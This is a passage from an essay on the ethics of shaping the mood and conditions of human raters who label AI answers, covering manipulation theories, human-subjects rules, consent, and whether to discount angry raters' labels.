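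Drugs can change people's moral judgements. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the activity of serotonin in the brain. In moral dilemmas like those described earlier, the volunteers were more likely to say that killing one person to save several was forbidden after taking citalopram than after taking a placebo. Here too, nobody could check whether the change was an improvement.

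Raters would also find it hard to refuse a drug. In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who is not convinced that a drug is necessary but takes it because refusing would upset the doctor. They count this as manipulation. A rater whose next contract depends on a vendor may be under more pressure than the patient. Even a truly optional stimulant would affect raters who declined it if the vendor raised everyone's targets to match the faster workers.

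### Tests from the study of manipulation

Most philosophical accounts treat manipulation as bypassing someone's reason, as tricking them, or as pressuring them in ways short of coercion. Robert Noggle's 1996 account treats it as trickery. Noggle held that beliefs, attention and emotions each have an ideal, and that manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of it. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. In 2025 Noggle extended the idea to pressure and described manipulation in general as influence that works by inducing a mistake.

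This test is easy to apply to beliefs. A developer manipulates raters by telling them that an answer cites real sources when it does not. The test is only slightly harder to apply to attention. Suppose a self-driving car crashes once in a million journeys, and the developer shows raters a video of the crash to make them prefer cautious driving. The video is genuine, but it draws far more of their attention to the risk than the risk deserves.

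Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Influence is hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become so. They judge a nudge by whether it is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or corrects one. Nutrition labels are not manipulative, because shoppers can see them and they encourage reflection. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria may be manipulative, since it relies on people not noticing. They say manipulation can still be justified if it brings a large enough benefit.

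A longer deadline passes both parts of the test, because raters know about it and it corrects haste. Soft music that a developer adds to the rating page to make people more lenient fails both. If the developer tells raters about the music, it passes the first part, but it still doesn't help them see which answer is better.

One objection to this test is that nagging and peer pressure seem manipulative even when nobody hides them. Susser and colleagues reply that people can take an influence into account once they know about it. That reply is weaker for someone who depends on the work. If a vendor openly reminds raters every ten minutes how far they are from the majority, many will start to copy the majority. Developers therefore need to check for pressure separately.

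A developer might argue that every workplace puts people in some mood, so it may as well be a good one. Defenders of nudges make a similar argument about cafeterias, where some food has to be at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a packed train and cannot avoid bumping into people. Jones uses this as cover to push a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse the push.

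The example shows that an influence is not justified just because it is inevitable, but someone still has to choose the lighting, the length of the session and the order of the questions. When no choice is neutral, the developer can vary the condition at random, as with the order of two answers, or let raters choose it themselves.

### Whether paid raters count as research subjects

Researchers who experiment on people usually need their consent and an ethics board's approval. In the United States, these requirements come from the Common Rule, federal regulations for institutions that accept federal money or have agreed to follow them. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) examines whether the regulations protect people who produce data for AI systems.

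Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through an intervention or interaction, and then uses or analyses that information. An intervention includes any manipulation of the person or their surroundings for research purposes. Research means a systematic investigation that aims at generalisable knowledge.

Whether a rater counts as a research subject depends largely on whether the data collected are about the rater. A label that calls an answer rude comes from the rater but is about the answer. Kaushik and colleagues point out that researchers often do this labelling themselves, and nobody then regards them as subjects of their own study. A paid worker who does the same task is likewise an extra member of the research team.

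By contrast, workers are clearly subjects if researchers randomly assign them to different conditions to learn which produce better data. In one such study, some workers earned 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage, while others earned an additional 15 cents whenever their question fooled an AI model. The researchers then compared the two groups' questions.

Ethics boards disagree about the less clear cases. Whittier College's guidance says interviews about things, products or policies may not count as research on human subjects, while Loyola University's counts any published study that collects data by interacting with participants.

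Under Kaushik and colleagues' reading of the Common Rule, raters become research subjects when a university team tests whether rest, a briefing or a calming exercise improves their labels. If a company routinely gives all its raters a calming exercise without testing it, the rule does not apply because the company is not studying them. A company that tests the exercise but keeps the results private may not be doing research as the rule defines it either. Raters may therefore have the least protection when a developer has not tested whether the intervention works.

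The Common Rule exempts some low-risk studies, including benign behavioural interventions on adults who agree in advance. The exemption could cover a breathing exercise but not a drug. An ethics board has to confirm that a study is exempt.

Of 703 papers on language technology that used paid online workers between 2015 and 2020, only 14 described an ethics review or an exemption. Recent papers give varied reasons for going without a review. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes its labelling as innocuous. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) explains that its raters were salaried staff, not external subjects. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the dataset of rated conversations with the same name, explains that members of a related lab did the labelling during paid working time, that they knew what the labels were for, and that the task collected no sensitive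 information about them.

All three teams may have been right that they needed no review, but a study isn't exempt just because it is harmless or its raters are employees. Kaushik and colleagues argue that whether someone counts as a human subject should depend on the activity, not on who performs it. A salaried rater in an experiment on fatigue is as much a subject as a freelancer.

Kaushik and colleagues also describe a loophole in which one team collects labels from workers and releases them without names, and another team then analyses how the workers behaved. It may be that neither study needs a review, although a single study that did both would. They propose closing part of this loophole by extending the definition to researchers who release information about people as well as those who analyse it.

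Some people do not want to classify every rater as a research subject, because ordinary raters are workers and should be protected by employment and safety rules. Those rules matter for breaks and pay, but a vendor cannot learn from a limit on working hours whether it may calm its staff before they judge a political answer. It still has to consider whether calming them would be manipulation.

### Consent before and endorsement afterwards

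A person gives consent before an intervention and endorsement after it has changed them. Their earlier and later selves can disagree, as natural and influenced Bob did about the conspiracy theories. Requiring both consent and endorsement, as Pettigrew proposed, rules out many abuses, but either can be defective.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people cannot make some choices by imagining how they will turn out. One of Paul's examples is the chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has become one recommends it, but nobody can know beforehand what it is like, and the change would alter what a person cares about. Vampires may recommend it because their lives are good or only because their tastes have changed. Paul's real-life example is having a first child.

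Very little in rating work is transformative in this sense. Most people know what it is like to be rested or calm, so they can give informed consent to a break or a breathing exercise. But someone who has never taken a psychedelic drug cannot have the same understanding when consenting to judge under its influence. Long training may also change people in ways they could not foresee. For instance, a year of scoring conversations by a fixed rule might alter how they listen to their friends.

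If the effect wears off, the developer can ask the rater a third time. A rater who took a stimulant on Monday can compare Monday's verdicts with their ordinary ones on Wednesday, when the drug no longer affects their judgement. This check works less well for some states. Anger usually fades by itself, so the rater will tend to be calm when comparing and to favour the calm verdict, even if the angry one was right.

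People sometimes bind their later selves in advance. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his orders while the Sirens were singing. In a harder case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to. In middle age, he asks. Parfit thought she could plausibly see herself as bound to the young man, and the older man as unable to speak for him.

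Carroll and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an AI system facing a request of this kind. Alice tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later she asks it to order some.

Ulysses has a stronger claim to be obeyed than the young nobleman because he knew what the Sirens' song did to people. The nobleman only guessed what his older self would think, and the older man may have learned something. This suggests that a rater who has judged hundreds of answers both when calm and when angry can reasonably decide in advance which of their own labels should count less. A new rater has less basis for deciding this. Either rater's instruction should apply only to their own labels, and they should be able to withdraw it for future work.

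### Calming angry raters

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a new law that makes it harder for an ethnic minority to vote. Answer A sets out what supporters and critics say, in neutral language. Answer B calls the law discriminatory and explains why. Of 100 raters, 40 are angry that A treats the law as open to debate, and 32 of these choose B. Among the other 60, 24 choose B, so B wins by 56 to 44.

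The developer thinks anger has distorted the result and asks everyone to do a ten-minute breathing exercise before judging. Eight of the angry raters then switch to A, and A wins 52 to 48.

The developer's view of anger has a long history and some experimental support. The Roman philosopher Seneca repeated a saying that anger is a brief madness. In 1994 Galen Bodenhausen and colleagues reported that angry participants relied more on stereotypes when judging other people than participants in a neutral mood did.

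Amia Srinivasan argues in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that anger is apt if it responds to a real moral wrong and is in proportion to it. Apt anger may do the angry person no good, so anger can be unhelpful without being mistaken. Srinivasan compares the capacity for apt anger to the capacity to appreciate beauty. Someone who knows every fact about a painting but is never moved by it is missing something, and so is someone who knows that a law is unjust and feels nothing. Srinivasan was writing about oppressed people who are told that anger harms their cause, and argues that having to choose between apt anger and one's own interests is itself an injustice.

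If the law is unjust and the anger is proportionate, the breathing exercise leaves raters with less anger than the situation deserves. By Noggle's earlier test, this is manipulation. If the law is reasonable and the raters have misunderstood it, the exercise removes an inappropriate emotion and passes the test. To know whether it may calm the raters, the developer therefore has to decide first whether the law is unjust, which is close to the question it wanted the raters to answer.

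Philosophers also disagree about whether an influence is manipulative only when the emotion is actually unsuitable. On Noggle's version, it depends on whether the manipulator thinks the emotion unsuitable, so a developer who sincerely believed that anger always distorts judgement would not be manipulating raters by calming them, even if the belief were false. On Michael Klenk's 2022 account, people manipulate others if they do not care whether their method shows them any reasons for what they want them to think. A breathing exercise calms apt and misplaced anger alike, so even a sincere developer would be manipulating raters by using one without considering whether their anger was apt.

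Announcing the exercise removes the objection that the influence is hidden. Raters could consent to it, and many might enjoy it. But they might not realise that its purpose was to make them choose B less often, in which case they would not know what they were consenting to.

A rater may be rightly angry about the law and still label answers badly, for example by overlooking that answer B gives the wrong date for the vote. The developer can use items with known answers to check whether angry raters miss more errors, especially in answers they agree with. This test would not show whether a chatbot ought to call the law discriminatory.

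The developer could also try less intrusive methods. It could give raters the text of the law and figures on who would lose the vote, which would calm those who had misunderstood the law but might make others angrier. It could also change the question from "Which answer do you prefer?" to "Which answer would better help someone who has not heard of this law?", which raters can answer while still angry.

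### Giving angry labels less weight

The developer could leave the raters alone and correct the labels. If labels from angry raters count half, B has 16 + 24 = 40 of 80 weighted votes, and the answers tie. If those labels are excluded, B gets 24 of 60 votes, or 40%.

Ignoring the angry raters' labels gives A a bigger lead than calming the raters did (60% to 40% instead of 52% to 48%), because it also discards the judgements they would make when calm. Of the 40 angry raters, 24 still chose B when calm. If many of the angry raters belong to the minority, the correction also removes the people who know most about how the law works in practice.

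Calming raters wrongs them in a different way from overruling them. Calming affects their state of mind, possibly beyond the task, but is difficult to do without their cooperation. Overruling leaves their minds untouched but treats their considered answers as symptoms of bias. A developer can also overrule raters without their knowledge, which leaves them no chance to object.

To discount angry labels, the developer must also know which raters are angry. It could have an AI system read raters' comments for signs of emotion, but a company could abuse this information. Susser and colleagues recall a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt stressed, defeated or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. A vendor that knows when its raters are upset could choose that moment to offer them worse terms. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest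 using the share of distressing prompts a rater has recently seen and the time between judgements, which is less intrusive because nobody has to monitor the rater's feelings.

Horter and colleagues, whose AI judge gives less weight to labels that seem biased, answer the charge of paternalism partly by pointing to the effect on the system's users. A mental shortcut may help someone who has to decide quickly, but a system that learns it will pass it on to people who may accept its advice with little questioning.

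Protecting patients is a good reason to discount a rater's mistaken label on a medical answer, but it is not really a defence of paternalism, which means overriding people for their own good. The rater is working on the patients' behalf. The charge of paternalism applies better when people judge answers for themselves, as users do when they click a thumbs-up. For example, a company is being paternalistic if it ignores a user's preference for blunt answers because it thinks gentle ones are healthier.

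Conitzer and colleagues worry that correcting feedback might remove valuable information, and that someone could deliberately use correction to get rid of inconvenient feedback. For example, if raters are angry because a chatbot plays down a data breach at the company that made it, the company has an interest in classifying their anger as a distortion.

Conitzer and colleagues also discuss anonymity, a voting principle under which the result must not change if two voters swap ballots before handing them in. Giving less weight to labels from angry raters violates it, because the same ballot counts for less when an angry rater casts it. They leave open whether the principle should apply to AI feedback, since developers may have good reasons to give experienced raters more weight.

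A developer can reduce the risk of abuse by setting the rule before seeing which answer it favours and applying it to anger on every side. If the rule discounts people who are angry at the law's critics as heavily as people who are angry at the law, it is at least not a tool for one party. Someone could check this if an outside body held the original labels.

### What the rater is there to do

How serious it is to overrule a rater depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that developers often confuse.

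Designers may use raters to apply the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time for. They then have no reason to let a rater's judgement stand when it differs from theirs. OpenAI's researchers wrote in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. With raters used this way, calming them in the voting example helps only if the designers would have judged calmly themselves, and it would be simpler for the designers to label the answers.

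Raters may instead provide evidence. If the evidence is about a fact, such as whether a quotation is accurate, and angry raters make more mistakes, it is reasonable to give their labels less weight. If it is about what the public thinks, anger is part of what the developer is trying to measure. A poll on the voting law would be a bad poll if it left out everyone who was angry about the law or calmed them before asking their opinion.

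Finally, raters may have authority to decide how the system should behave, like a small legislature. Coyne thinks a single rater has no such authority, but a randomly chosen or representative group can have it if the designers agree to be bound by its decisions. The designers would then have no more right to discount angry members than a government has to discount angry members of parliament. Calming them without their agreement would be worse, because the group's authority depends on its independence.

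Coyne recommends choosing a role for each part of the work instead of one for the whole system. For the two answers about the voting law, a developer could ask people with legal knowledge whether the stated facts are correct, and ask a representative group how far a chatbot should go in criticising laws. Only the first group's labels could be corrected against an answer key.

### Who decides, and who is told

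In practice, the developer decides which state is good for judging, and it also pays for the labels and has a commercial interest in the result. People who dismiss others' choices as irrational may also be mistaking a difference in values for a defect. Sarah Skwire made a similar criticism of George Akerlof and Robert Shiller's book on manipulative marketing, suggesting that they called some practices manipulative because they could not believe consumers would otherwise make such choices.

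Raters and the people a system will affect could instead choose the conditions before seeing particular answers, as in the rule that a rater sets for their own labels. This is still not neutral, because people choosing in a quiet meeting room may undervalue what they would notice when angry. To reduce that risk, the group could include people who have recently been angry about the issue, and could revise the conditions after trying them.

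Raters need to know what the developer is doing to them and why, including any effect the developer expects this to have on their verdicts. They should know whether the developer records their moods or discounts some of their labels. They should also know whose standard to apply. A rater told only to choose the more harmless answer may follow company policy, public opinion or personal conviction, and Coyne suggests that unclear instructions may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

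Raters who are told about a correction can try to get round it. If angry comments reduce a label's weight, raters will learn to write calm ones. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of strategic rating in which two people give an answer 6 out of 10, and a third, who thinks it deserves 3, gives it 0 to pull the average down from 5 to 4. If the developer uses the median, the middle score, the result is 6 either way, so exaggerating achieves nothing. A developer worried about strategic raters should look for rules like this, which still work when everybody knows them, before resorting to secrecy.

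The public needs to know whether raters were extending the company's judgement, giving evidence or deciding. Coyne warns against a kind of responsibility laundering, in which a company gives the impression that independent people settled how its system behaves, although it selected them for agreeing with it and overruled them when they didn't. The company would also have to publish the conditions under which people judged and the uncorrected results. If it calmed the 100 raters and then announced that people prefer the neutral answer about the voting law, nobody outside would know that 56 of them had first chosen the other answer.
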